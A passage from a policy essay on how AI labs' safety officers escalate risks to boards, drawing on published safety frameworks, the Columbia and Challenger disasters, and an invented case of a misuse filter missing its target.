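But the procedure covers public disclosure after something has gone wrong, and as Fried and Sabin describe it, an employee's last appeal is to executives. It doesn't involve the Safety and Security Committee, so a director might first read about an incident in the newspaper. OpenAI could easily add the committee as the final step, or at least send it a list of the cases in which the reviewers overruled someone.

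### Five other developers

Five other developers published safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and some have probably revised them since. The table shows who handled a serious risk under the 2025 versions.

| Developer | Who reviewed the risk | Highest recipient named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, one of them led by its co-founder Shane Legg | A Google-wide trust and compliance council |
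| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team, which decided on release |
| Microsoft | Staff who assessed the model's capabilities | Executives in charge of AI governance, with general oversight by the board |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each major risk, whom the company intended to appoint | None above the risk owners, though staff could take imminent threats to government agencies |
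| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | A governance board of managers, including the chief responsible AI officer | The executive leadership committee |

G42 came closest to having a designated officer, because its framework named a senior manager whose whole job was responsible AI. That manager sat on a "governance board", but this was a committee of employees, not the board of directors. None of the five arrangements gave a named person the right to meet privately with the directors.

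SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the four areas it graded was risk governance, including whether a company had an executive risk officer, a board risk committee and an escalation procedure. Overall, the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

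These grades measure what companies wrote down, so a lab could raise its score by announcing a risk officer whom everyone ignores, and would get no credit for letting staff call directors freely unless its framework mentioned it. The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Christiano's appointment. They are still useful evidence that weak written rules are normal in the industry, which matters because an officer under pressure needs written rules to point to.

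### Whether the officer must warn, and whether anyone must answer

An accounting officer in a British government department knows when to object, whom to tell and what the minister must then do. A safety officer at Anthropic or OpenAI gets much less guidance from the company's published documents.

Anthropic must tell its board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and its chief executive and safety officer must share their decisions on Risk Reports with the board. Neither rule requires the officer to report doubts before a decision. An officer who had misgivings about a release, approved it anyway and never mentioned them to a director would have followed the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the advisory group to report to management and left it to the committee to ask for more information.

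Anthropic's policy doesn't stop the officer from going to the board without the chief executive, but the two send the Risk Reports to the board together. The policy lets staff bypass the officer in case the officer is the problem. It gives the officer no similar way to bypass the chief executive, even though the chief executive could equally be the problem. Unlike the head of risk at a European bank, the officer has no stated right to meet directors alone. An officer who is also a co-founder can probably get a meeting anyway, but a successor hired from outside might not, and would have no rule to cite.

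Directors rarely have to respond to the reports they receive. At Anthropic, they must approve or reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, but they don't have to act on any other report or on a quarterly list of employees' complaints. OpenAI's committee can order a halt, but the conditions that the attorneys general set do not include a deadline for answering an employee who requests a halt.

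Both companies may have stricter private rules, for example in their board committees' charters. Such rules could work well between an officer and directors who trust each other. But if the directors ignored the rules, employees and regulators would have no way to tell.

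## Deciding what to escalate, and raising it informally first

The published rules at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave a safety officer to decide alone which doubts the board should hear before a release. Even with a list of events that always require a warning, the officer has to judge how worried to be before raising any other concern, and how long to wait for an answer.

### Which events should trigger a warning

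Automatic rules suit events that people can agree on even when they disagree about the danger.

| Event | Example | Automatic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the safety framework | The team skips a test that the framework requires | Yes |
| Missed safeguard target | A filter fails more tests than the lab promised | Yes |
| Disputed evidence | The safety team and the chief scientist read the same result differently | Judgement, unless the dispute is still open a week before release |
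| Pressure to shorten tests | A manager wants ten days of testing done in four | Judgement, unless the manager cuts a test plan that the directors have seen |
| Information withheld from the board | The directors' papers leave out a bad result | Judgement, unless someone tells the officer to keep quiet |

Anyone can compare a test result with its limit, so the officer needs no special courage to report that the lab has breached it. Like the British accounting officer, the officer can say that the rule required the report.

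Deciding whether to escalate disputed evidence is harder, because researchers often argue about test results and most of these arguments don't matter. Two testers who disagree about one borderline answer can settle it themselves, but if the safety team and the chief scientist disagree about whether the model can break into hospital networks, the directors should hear from both.

Managers may also reasonably ask whether a test could finish sooner. The officer should worry if the shorter test could no longer detect the problem it was designed for. If a manager cuts tests from a plan that the directors have already seen, the directors need to know, because they are still relying on those tests.

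Every summary for the board leaves something out, and the officer has to judge whether an omission would mislead the directors. But an officer who is told to keep something from the directors should always warn them, however minor the subject, because an officer who obeys such an instruction cannot do the job.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a lab plans to release a model in 14 days. The model has a filter that should block requests for help with breaking into computer networks, and the lab has promised that the filter will fail no more than 1% of tests. Testers try 400 forbidden requests, and 12 get through, a failure rate of 3%.

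Another 400 requests might give a different rate. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. That whole range is above the limit, so the result is unlikely to be bad luck. If the filter's true failure rate were 1%, the testers would see four failures on average, and fewer than one in a thousand such tests would produce 12 or more.

If each attempt were independent, a criminal who tried 50 different requests would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one past a filter that fails 3% of the time. The chance would still be about 40% with a filter that met the 1% limit.

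The missed target automatically triggers a warning, but colleagues may try to change the test so that the model appears to meet the target. If they added 800 easy requests that the filter always blocks, the failure rate would fall to exactly 1% without the model becoming any safer. The lab should finalize the set of test requests before anyone sees the results.

### Why warning needs less evidence than stopping

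The test shows how often the filter fails. The chance of a disaster also depends on who uses the model and what they could do without it, so the officer has to guess. Suppose the officer puts the chance that releasing the model now leads to a $2 billion harm at 0.5%, and thinks that fixing the filter first would avoid 80% of that expected harm. The expected saving from the fix is:

0.5% × $2 billion × 80% = $8 million

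A special board meeting costs about $50,000 in preparation and directors' time. Delaying the release until the filter works costs $20 million. If the chance of disaster is 0.5%, the expected saving from preventing it is $8 million, which is 160 times the cost of the meeting but less than half the cost of the delay. At a 2% chance, the expected saving is $32 million and the delay is worth it. The delay breaks even at 1.25%.

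A warning may still be useful if the officer's own figures do not justify a delay, though the chief executive could object that it is pointless. The officer's 0.5% may be an average of two different possibilities. Perhaps there is a one in four chance that the filter has a serious flaw, which would make the risk of disaster 2%, and a three in four chance that the 12 failures are harmless, which would make it almost zero.

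If the directors meet and find out which case is true, they can delay only in the bad one, spending $20 million to save $32 million, a gain of $12 million. Since the bad case has a one in four chance, the meeting is worth $3 million on average, before the cost of any extra tests. It would pay for itself even with a one in 60 chance of uncovering the truth. The directors may also find something cheaper than a delay, such as releasing the model to a few trusted customers first.

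An officer can warn the board without believing that the release should stop. This matters because a busy executive is likely to ask whether the officer wants to cancel the launch, and an officer who says no may feel there is nothing left to report.

These calculations depend on guesses. Nobody could tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk using 400 tests, yet the difference decides whether to delay. That seems a good reason to show the directors the guesses instead of letting the officer decide alone. The lab also pays the whole cost of a delay, while other people would suffer much of the harm. If the lab expected to pay for only a quarter of the damage, its accountants would value a 2% risk at $8 million and advise against waiting. If the 1% limit is in the lab's published framework, releasing the model would probably also violate California's SB 53, regardless of the calculations.

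### Most warnings will be false alarms

Suppose employees bring the officer 200 concerns in a year, of which four are serious. The officer checks each one and escalates 90% of the serious concerns and only 10% of the others.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total | Share that is serious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerns raised | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |
| After one check | 3.6 | 19.6 | 23.2 | 16% |
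| After a second, equally good check | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 62% |

The officer escalates about 23 concerns, and roughly five out of six turn out not to be serious. Even so, a concern that passes the officer's check is eight times as likely to be serious as one that has just arrived. A chief executive who counted only the false alarms might wrongly conclude that the officer panics easily.

Twenty-three special meetings would cost more than $1 million a year. The larger problem is that directors who came in every two weeks, usually for nothing, would soon stop preparing. A second check would cut the number of meetings to about five, most of them for serious concerns, but out of 20 serious concerns it would also raise the number missed from two to about four. This assumes that the second person makes different mistakes from the first. Someone who asked the same colleagues the same questions would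 add little.

This suggests three levels of escalation.

1. The officer records and checks every concern, about 200 a year.
2. The officer discusses the 23 or so that survive with a director, usually the chair of the board's safety committee. A short call costs very little, so it does not matter that most of these concerns come to nothing.
3. The officer sends a formal warning to the whole committee about the five or so that still look serious, and about every automatic trigger.

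Concerns that meet an automatic trigger skip the checks, because a serious concern can get lost at any of them. The officer should still confirm that the triggering event happened, since the testers may have miscounted. For other concerns, the chair can advise the officer not to send a formal warning but should not be able to forbid it. Otherwise one director could keep a warning from the rest of the board.

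An auditor who reread 20 of the about 177 concerns the officer rejected would probably find no serious ones, because on average the officer wrongly rejects fewer than one. Reopening a rejected concern whenever a second person reports the same thing would be more useful.

### Why people keep quiet

All of this assumes that employees tell the officer what worries them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from various industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve of the 40 feared being labelled, for example as a "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging relationships, 10 thought speaking up would change nothing, and 9 feared punishment, such as losing a promotion.

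The interviewees were part-time business students at one university, and their issues included pay and lazy colleagues, so the study does not show how often people hide dangers. But their fears are plausible in a lab, where a tester needs help from the researchers every day. A promise not to punish anyone deals only with the last of these fears.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A safety officer should therefore not take silence in a meeting as agreement, and should ask people separately.

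People speak up more readily when the danger is clear. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, asked 1,013 nurses and doctors in cancer care about a hypothetical supervisor who failed to check a prescription. Between 74% and 96% said they would speak up, depending on the details, though fewer may do so in practice. Staff who were not managers found the decision harder. For *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (2014), Schwappach and Gehring interviewed 32 cancer doctors and nurses and found that preventing serious harm to patients was a strong motive for speaking up. An AI tester has less of this motive because the tester sees a failure rate rather than a patient.

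Feeling powerless also keeps people quiet, according to three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Encouraging them to speak up may not be enough. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmes to get hospital staff to speak up have had disappointing results because the surrounding culture does not support them.

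Anonymous channels help less in small teams. *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* quotes British radiographers who feared that colleagues would work out who had complained, particularly in small departments. If only three people ran the filter test, the release manager can probably guess which of them complained about it.

The evidence from AI companies is more limited. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than being fired. Campaigners probably hear most from people who are already unhappy. AIWI also found that in most of its case studies of technology whistleblowers, the person raised the concern internally first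 and usually went outside the company only after that failed.

A safety officer can make speaking up more ordinary by asking every tester before each release whether there is any result the directors would want to know about. Testers can then raise a concern by answering a routine question, without having to volunteer a complaint.

### Columbia and the three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off its fuel tank. The foam hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

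Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch. They could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The official investigators' account, reproduced in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, describes three requests.

- On the second day of the flight, the head of the group reviewing the launch film asked a shuttle manager for pictures.
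- On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked a second shuttle manager what it would take to get them. This manager rang the Defense Department, but stressed that he was only gathering information.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering managers. He asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

On the seventh day, the first shuttle manager asked the military to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

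That July, Ham said she had never received a formal request, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). This is consistent with the investigators' account, in which Rocha sent his written request to managers outside the shuttle program, and the other requests were made by telephone between people who were not sure who could approve them.

The engineers mistook the cancellation for a final answer to their own request. They then discussed whether they had a "mandatory need" for pictures, though most of them could not later explain the phrase to investigators. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day he turned down an offer to pursue the pictures through another part of NASA. He thought the managers would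 not change their minds without firm data.

The engineers needed pictures to find out whether the wing was dangerous, but managers wanted proof of danger before they would get any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. The engineers only wanted to investigate, but the managers were in effect demanding the evidence needed to justify stopping an operation.

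The engineers also weakened their own case. They used a computer model meant for far smaller debris, discounted its alarming result, and concluded that they had not found a danger to the flight. A manager summarized their analysis aloud to the mission team, including the uncertainty, but without the engineers' charts. The official minutes of that meeting did not mention the foam.

NASA had safety officials who could have taken up the request. The most senior of them heard about it but deferred to the shuttle's managers. The investigators called the safety staff at the meetings "passive", and those staff gave the engineers no other way to raise their doubts.

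Pictures might not have saved Columbia's crew. NASA later judged that a second shuttle could have reached them before their supplies ran out, but its study assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day and that hurried launch preparations went smoothly. The investigators still recommended requiring pictures of every shuttle in orbit. Engineers would then get them without having to persuade anyone, which is also the main advantage of an automatic trigger.

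### Whom to ask, and what to write down

In the invented example, the officer learns about the 12 failures on a Monday morning. The conversations could go in this order.

1. On Monday the officer asks the testers whether the count is right, which requests got through, and whether anyone disagrees with the result.
2. The same afternoon the officer asks the manager responsible for the filter whether the team can fix it, and by when.
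3. On Tuesday the officer asks the executive in charge of the release whether it will wait for the fix.
4. Later on Tuesday the officer rings the chair of the safety committee, whatever the executive has said.

Starting with the testers lets the officer get the facts right and avoids embarrassing anyone over a miscount. The officer should skip anyone whose conduct is part of the problem. If an executive has removed the test result from the directors' papers, the officer should call the chair first.

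The officer should ask for a particular decision by a particular time, such as "Will the release wait until the filter passes, and can you tell me by noon on Wednesday?" A vaguer remark, such as "I'm a bit worried about the filter", is easy to agree with and forget. The officer should also say openly that this is a request, and ask who has the authority to grant it. If Columbia's engineers had done this, they might have learned within a day that their request had never reached Ham.

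After each conversation, the officer writes a short note, such as "Monday, 4 p.m. Told the filter manager that 12 of 400 requests (3%) got through, against a limit of 1%. Asked for a fix before release. She will reply by noon on Wednesday." The officer sends the manager a copy so that she can correct it. The note should state only facts, since guesses about other people's motives will start an argument.

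The lab should require officers to take these notes every time, to avoid the kind of complaint that officers faced in Birmingham. An officer who takes notes only when worried seems to be building a case against somebody.

### Regular private sessions with the committee

The officer should also meet the safety committee every month without executives present, as the IIA recommends for the head of internal audit. With about 23 concerns a year, each meeting would cover about two. The meetings should go ahead even when there is nothing to report, so that holding one does not signal a crisis. The committee can add another before a major release.

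Directors can make these sessions easier by always asking what the officer decided not to raise formally that month, and why. An officer afraid of seeming alarmist can answer that question without having to start the conversation. Directors should also ask which executives have yet to answer the officer.

Executives may dislike these meetings and so tell the officer less. The directors may also hear only one side. The officer can reduce both problems by telling the executives beforehand which subjects will come up, unless the concern is about them. The executives can then send the committee their own account.

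### When a concern becomes formal

Informal talks can go on until the model has been released, even if nobody refuses to act, so the lab needs a deadline after which an unresolved concern becomes a formal warning. The lab could allow a quarter of the time left before the release, up to five working days. With 14 days left, the officer would have three and a half days, until Thursday evening. In the Friday example, with two days left, informal talks would end after about 12 hours. A quarter is arbitrary, but it leaves most of the time for the directors.

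The deadline for escalating a problem should run from when the officer learns of it, because an officer who waits to feel certain may wait too long. A promise to look into the problem should not remove the deadline. If the problem is a missed target, only a successful retest or proof of a counting error should remove it, and the chair should be told about either. If the concern depends on judgement, the officer may also drop it after writing down why.

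With a fixed deadline, people may speak less freely if they know that a conversation could end up in front of the board. The lab can limit this by applying the deadline only to the officer's own concerns. Other employees should still be able to ask an informal question without starting the procedure, as they can at Anthropic. But the deadline also makes the next step less personal, because the officer can say that the time has run out without having to announce that a colleague's answer was inadequate.

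In the example, the executive replies on Wednesday that the team will fix the filter three weeks after the release. The answer is clear and prompt, but the filter would still be over its limit on release day, so the officer starts writing a memo to the committee on Thursday evening.

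## Writing a formal warning and getting an answer

By Thursday evening the executive in charge of the release has declined to wait for the filter, so the officer has to explain the problem to directors who may know little about it. The formal warning must tell them what is wrong, what they could do and when they have to decide. It must also reach them without anyone softening it. The warning given before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-documented case of one that met neither requirement.

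### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because cold weather might make the rings seal more slowly, but it then changed its advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening, largely from the testimony of the people involved.

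The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol calculated that the coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past them. On a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, understood this as a request for a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that Thiokol had some questions. Lovingood wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, but Reinartz decided not to.

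On a second call, at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F. His team had prepared its charts in a hurry, some of them by hand. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, explained that cold rubber is hard and slow to fill a gap, but when someone asked him to quantify the danger, he didn't have the data. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might be unable to meet it until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

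Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching but stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. The most senior manager then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

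Witnesses disagreed about who had caused the reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of Mulloy's NASA center, to accommodate a major customer. Lund said he was used to proving to NASA that a booster was ready, but had found himself trying to prove that this one would fail. Seventeen years later, Columbia's engineers were also expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

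At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the rings, because Mulloy thought his level of management had settled the matter. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of their center, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. Lucas also saw a fax recommending launch, signed by Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president. Lucas was not in the chain of launch approvals, and he did not tell anyone in it about the concern.

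Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. People may well say this after a disaster, but the commission also thought a launch that day would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

Earlier written warnings had not reached these officials either. Thompson's August 1985 memo about the seals, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, was addressed to a project engineer. In July, NASA had placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the seals. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and Aldrich, Moore and Thomas did not know it existed.

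### What goes in the memo

A lab's safety officer can guard against most of these failures by covering nine points, in this order.

1. **The rule.** The officer names the trigger, which here is the missed 1% limit. Mulloy could treat the rings as a minor matter partly because NASA had no rule about how cold they could be.
2. **The addressee.** The officer writes to people who can stop the release, by name, and lists everyone else who gets a copy.
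3. **The time limit.** This is the moment after which the directors can no longer prevent the harm, usually the release itself.
4. **The evidence and its uncertainty.** The officer gives the numbers, the range around them and what nobody knows. An officer without numbers can still say how far the plan goes beyond anything the lab has tested, which was Boisjoly's real argument.
5. **The strongest contrary view.** The officer states it in words that the people who hold it accept. Otherwise they will spend the meeting complaining that the memo is unfair.
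6. **The options.** At least one should lie between releasing and cancelling. Thiokol's first suggestion, a wait of a few hours, was much easier to accept than a limit that might ground the shuttle until April.
7. **The recommendation.** The officer picks one option in a plain sentence.
8. **The decision requested.** The officer asks a question that the directors can answer with yes or no.
9. **The date for an answer.** The officer also says what happens if no answer comes.

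A warning can fail if its recommendation is vague. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its division president in California told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. At the meeting, one of them said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a caution and went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, and the commission agreed with Aldrich that what Rockwell had said was hard to read as a recommendation against launching.

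In the invented example, the officer's memo might read as follows.

> To the safety committee, with a copy to the chief executive: Public release is planned for 9 a.m. on Monday, day 14, but our safety framework forbids it while the filter fails more than 1% of tests. The filter let through 12 of 400 forbidden requests (3%), and the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. We do not know how much the 12 answers would help a criminal, but my guess is a 0.5% chance of a $2 billion harm. The head of the release believes that the answers contain only public information and that waiting would waste $20 million. She has approved this wording and may be right. The committee could (A) change the framework and release to everyone on day 14, (B) release to 20 vetted customers on day 14 and to everyone once the filter passes, or (C) release to nobody until the filter passes, about three weeks later.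 I recommend B, or C if outside security experts find the answers dangerous. Will the committee hold public release until the filter passes? I need a written answer by noon on Wednesday, day 9. Public release may not go ahead before the committee answers.

The officer should keep the 0.5% figure in the warning and call it a guess, even though it is the part most likely to cause trouble. The chief executive can say that the officer made it up, and a lawyer could later read it aloud in court. But without it, one director may imagine a one in ten chance of disaster and another a one in a million chance, and they will argue without noticing that they disagree about the number.

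### Who receives it first, and whether the release waits

Sending the memo to the chief executive first is polite and can be useful. The chief executive may know something that the officer does not, or may agree to wait, in which case the board would not need to meet. But it also gives the chief executive a chance to talk the officer out of the warning before the board sees it. The Presidential Commission found that managers at Mulloy's center habitually tried to contain serious problems and solve them internally, and a chief executive may do the same with good intentions.

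Management has already had a chance to respond during the informal talks, so the officer should phone the chief executive, explain what is coming, and send the memo to the chief executive and the directors together an hour later. An hour gives the chief executive time to prepare for the directors' calls but not to negotiate the wording.

A small committee is faster and more discreet than the full board, but two or three directors could suppress the warning. The officer can reduce this risk by sending every other director a one-line notice of the formal warning, with its subject and the date an answer is due. If the committee lacks the authority to stop a release or cannot meet in time, the officer should send the memo to the full board.

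The public release should wait for the committee's answer. The lab could later shut off access to the model, but it could not take back an answer the model had already given to a criminal. One objection is that waiting lets the officer delay any launch by writing a memo. In this example, a reply from the committee on day 9 costs the lab nothing. If the officer had found the problem two days before the launch and the directors needed three extra days, the delay would cost about $3 million, assuming the $20 million cost of a three-week delay is spread evenly. The directors can reduce that cost by answering sooner.

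### Who may change the text

Managers often have good reason to want changes to an officer's warning. The officer may have misread a chart or described a routine result as alarming, and directors who catch one mistake will doubt the rest. But managers who can edit a warning can also weaken it a phrase at a time. In the years before the Challenger accident, NASA played down the booster joint's growing problems in briefings and reports to management, according to the Presidential Commission.

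Management should therefore get a few hours to point out errors, and the officer should decide which corrections to make. The chief executive can then send the committee a separate reply, which the officer doesn't edit. If the officer withdraws the warning, the committee should still receive the original and the reason for withdrawing it. If NASA had followed such a rule, Aldrich would have received both of Thiokol's recommendations and would probably have asked why the company changed its position within half an hour.

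Lawyers can help by removing claims that the officer is not qualified to make, such as that the release would be illegal. But in the United States, legal privilege usually lets a company keep confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of court, so some companies will be tempted to have the officer address every warning to the general counsel and mark it "privileged".

The best argument for labeling the memo privileged is that an officer may write more frankly without the worry that it will be used in court. But the privilege belongs to the company, so the officer would need its permission to show the memo to an outsider. The company would be reluctant to give it, because sharing a privileged document can destroy the protection. A court may also reject the label, since the memo's main purpose is to get a decision about a release and only a small part of it concerns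 the law. Even if the court accepts the label, privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the court could still find out that 12 requests got through.

The simplest answer is to write two documents. The officer writes a memo with the facts, the options and a recommendation, and claims no privilege over it. If the directors want to know whether option A would break California law, the lawyers advise them in a separate letter, which can stay confidential.

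The lab should treat technical secrets in a similar way. The 12 successful requests amount to instructions for getting past the filter, so the officer should not email them to directors. The officer can put them in an annex that directors read on a secure computer at the office or with a security officer present. Some directors will not bother because this is inconvenient, but they should still have the right to read the annex, because otherwise they cannot check the officer's claim or the contrary view. The memo should make sense without the annex.

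### From day 0 to day 14

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 3, Monday to Thursday | Informal talks fail to get a fix before the release. The officer drafts the memo on Thursday evening. |
| 4, Friday | The lawyers and the head of the release suggest corrections by noon. The officer rings the chief executive at 1 p.m. and sends the memo at 2 p.m. The company secretary, who keeps the board's records, confirms by 5 p.m. that every committee member has it. |
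| 5 and 6, weekend | Two outside security experts read the 12 answers. |
| 7, Monday | The experts' findings and the chief executive's reply go to the committee by noon. |
| 8, Tuesday | The committee meets by telephone, first with the officer and the chief executive, then with the officer alone. |
| 9, Wednesday | The committee's written answer is due at noon. If it overrules the officer or misses the deadline, the company secretary sends the papers to an outside reader by 5 p.m. |
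| 10 to 13 | The lab prepares whichever release the committee has chosen. The outside reader can question the officer and the directors. |
| 14, Monday | The lab releases the model on the terms in the committee's answer. With no answer, there is no public release. |

The committee gets three working days to answer, and its answer comes five days before the launch, which leaves time to tell customers about a change. The confirmation on day 4 takes one person a few minutes and prevents the directors from saying later that they never saw the memo.

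If the officer had found the problem only two days before a launch, the same steps would have to fit into about a day. The committee could probably still meet, but the outside experts might not have time to report. The directors would then have to choose between waiting for the report and launching without it, and the officer should present the decision to them in those terms.

### Accepting the advice or ordering the release

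A lab could adapt the British written direction by allowing only two answers to a formal warning. Either the lab accepts the officer's recommendation, or someone with authority orders the release in writing and gives reasons.

The chief executive should be able to accept the advice alone, at any time, as long as the committee hears about it. An order to proceed despite the advice should come from the committee, or from the full board if the committee lacks the power. Letting the chief executive give that order would be faster and would put one identifiable person's name on the decision, as in Britain. But the chief executive is usually the person who wants the release, and the directors would learn of the warning only after the chief executive had rejected it.

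If the experts found nothing dangerous in the 12 answers, the committee might write:

> We have read the formal warning of day 4 and do not accept its recommendation. We are raising the filter's limit to 4% and will publish the change with our reasons. We order public release on day 14, because two outside experts found only public information in the 12 answers. This order lapses if a later test shows a failure rate above 4%, or if anyone uses the model to break into a network.

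Each director signs for or against. The committee's order, like a British direction, cannot make an unlawful release lawful, so the committee has to change the limit. California's SB 53 also requires the lab to publish its reasons for the change. Directors should treat any embarrassment about publishing their reasons as a sign that the reasons are weak.

The last sentence of the order borrows from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might change that. Without such a condition, an order based on 12 harmless answers could remain in force after the thirteenth proved dangerous.

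Challenger differs most from the British system in who signs. Hardy asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing, so the only signature on the fax that reassured Lucas came from the company that had backed down. NASA's managers signed nothing that night to record that they had argued against the first recommendation. A chief executive could likewise press a safety officer for a signed approval instead of giving a signed order. If the officer's consent is normally part of the release process, the lab's records should show that the committee ordered this release, and the officer should not have to approve it.

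The outside reader needs enough knowledge to understand the memo, permission to see the annex, and no financial stake in the lab. A government agency has the most authority, but it may have no staff free to read the memo and annex that week. An outside evaluator such as METR could read them in an afternoon but could not compel anyone to reply. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might suit the role, since Anthropic already has to brief the trustees regularly. But the trustees are part of the company's governance, so they would be better as the first reader than as the only one.

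No AI lab is known to have adopted the written direction, and there seems to be no published proposal to adapt it for one. The closest process is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI could turn this into a written direction by having the decision-maker sign a reply to each rejected recommendation, then sending the recommendation and the reply to the board's safety committee and to someone outside the company.

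### Whether it makes safety adversarial

Researchers may stop talking openly to an officer who might quote them to the board. Executives may start to treat every question as the beginning of a case against them. These risks are the main reason to begin with informal talks.

NASA introduced protections for dissenting opinions partly because of the Columbia investigators' findings (NASA, 2013). *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), written by three staff members at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, explains how the formal procedure for disagreement works there. Anyone, however junior, can file a Formal Dissent against a decision. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about, and then each sets out its view of the risks. If they cannot reach consensus, the dissenter can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.

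Senior engineers and safety staff who do not report to the project's managers guide the dissenter through this process. They are also supposed to tell the project manager that a dissent may be coming, explain the reasons for it, and try to settle the matter first. A lab could copy this role fairly easily by asking a respected researcher from another team to mediate between the officer and the head of the release.

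Hyde and colleagues describe three ways a technical dispute can drag on. Most commonly, a project decides to accept a risk, somebody still strongly disagrees, and the argument continues because nobody has filed a formal dissent to force a resolution. People can also delay a project by threatening to file a dissent without doing so, and a safety officer could misuse the threat of a memo in the same way. A fixed deadline for ending informal talks helps with both problems.

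This account comes from people who run the procedure at an agency where launches can be delayed, and they give no figures on how well it works. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinions*, managers should actively seek out people who disagree, not just tolerate them. Another benefit, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, is that the two sides present the issue more efficiently to the next level of management even when they fail to settle it, which would help a committee that has only an hour on the telephone.

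### Lawsuits and blame

If the lab releases the model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can use a memo predicting a $2 billion harm against the lab. Keeping the warning verbal would not protect the lab much, because the lawyers could still turn to the test results, the messages about them and the people who ran the tests. A written record can also help the directors by showing that they took the danger seriously, for example if they consulted two experts and gave sensible reasons for their decision.

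A memo does hurt a lab that ignores it, which is largely its purpose. The greater danger is that officers learn to write nothing, or to write so cautiously that no director could tell what they want. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by government certify AI developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would make an honest memo much less risky to write, but also less risky to ignore, so a certifier would need to check that the lab answers its officer's warnings.

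The other worry is that an officer will send memos about everything to avoid blame, then point to them after a disaster and say that nobody listened. The best protection is the requirement to recommend one option and state the case against it. An officer who has to do that for every memo will soon stop writing them about passing doubts.

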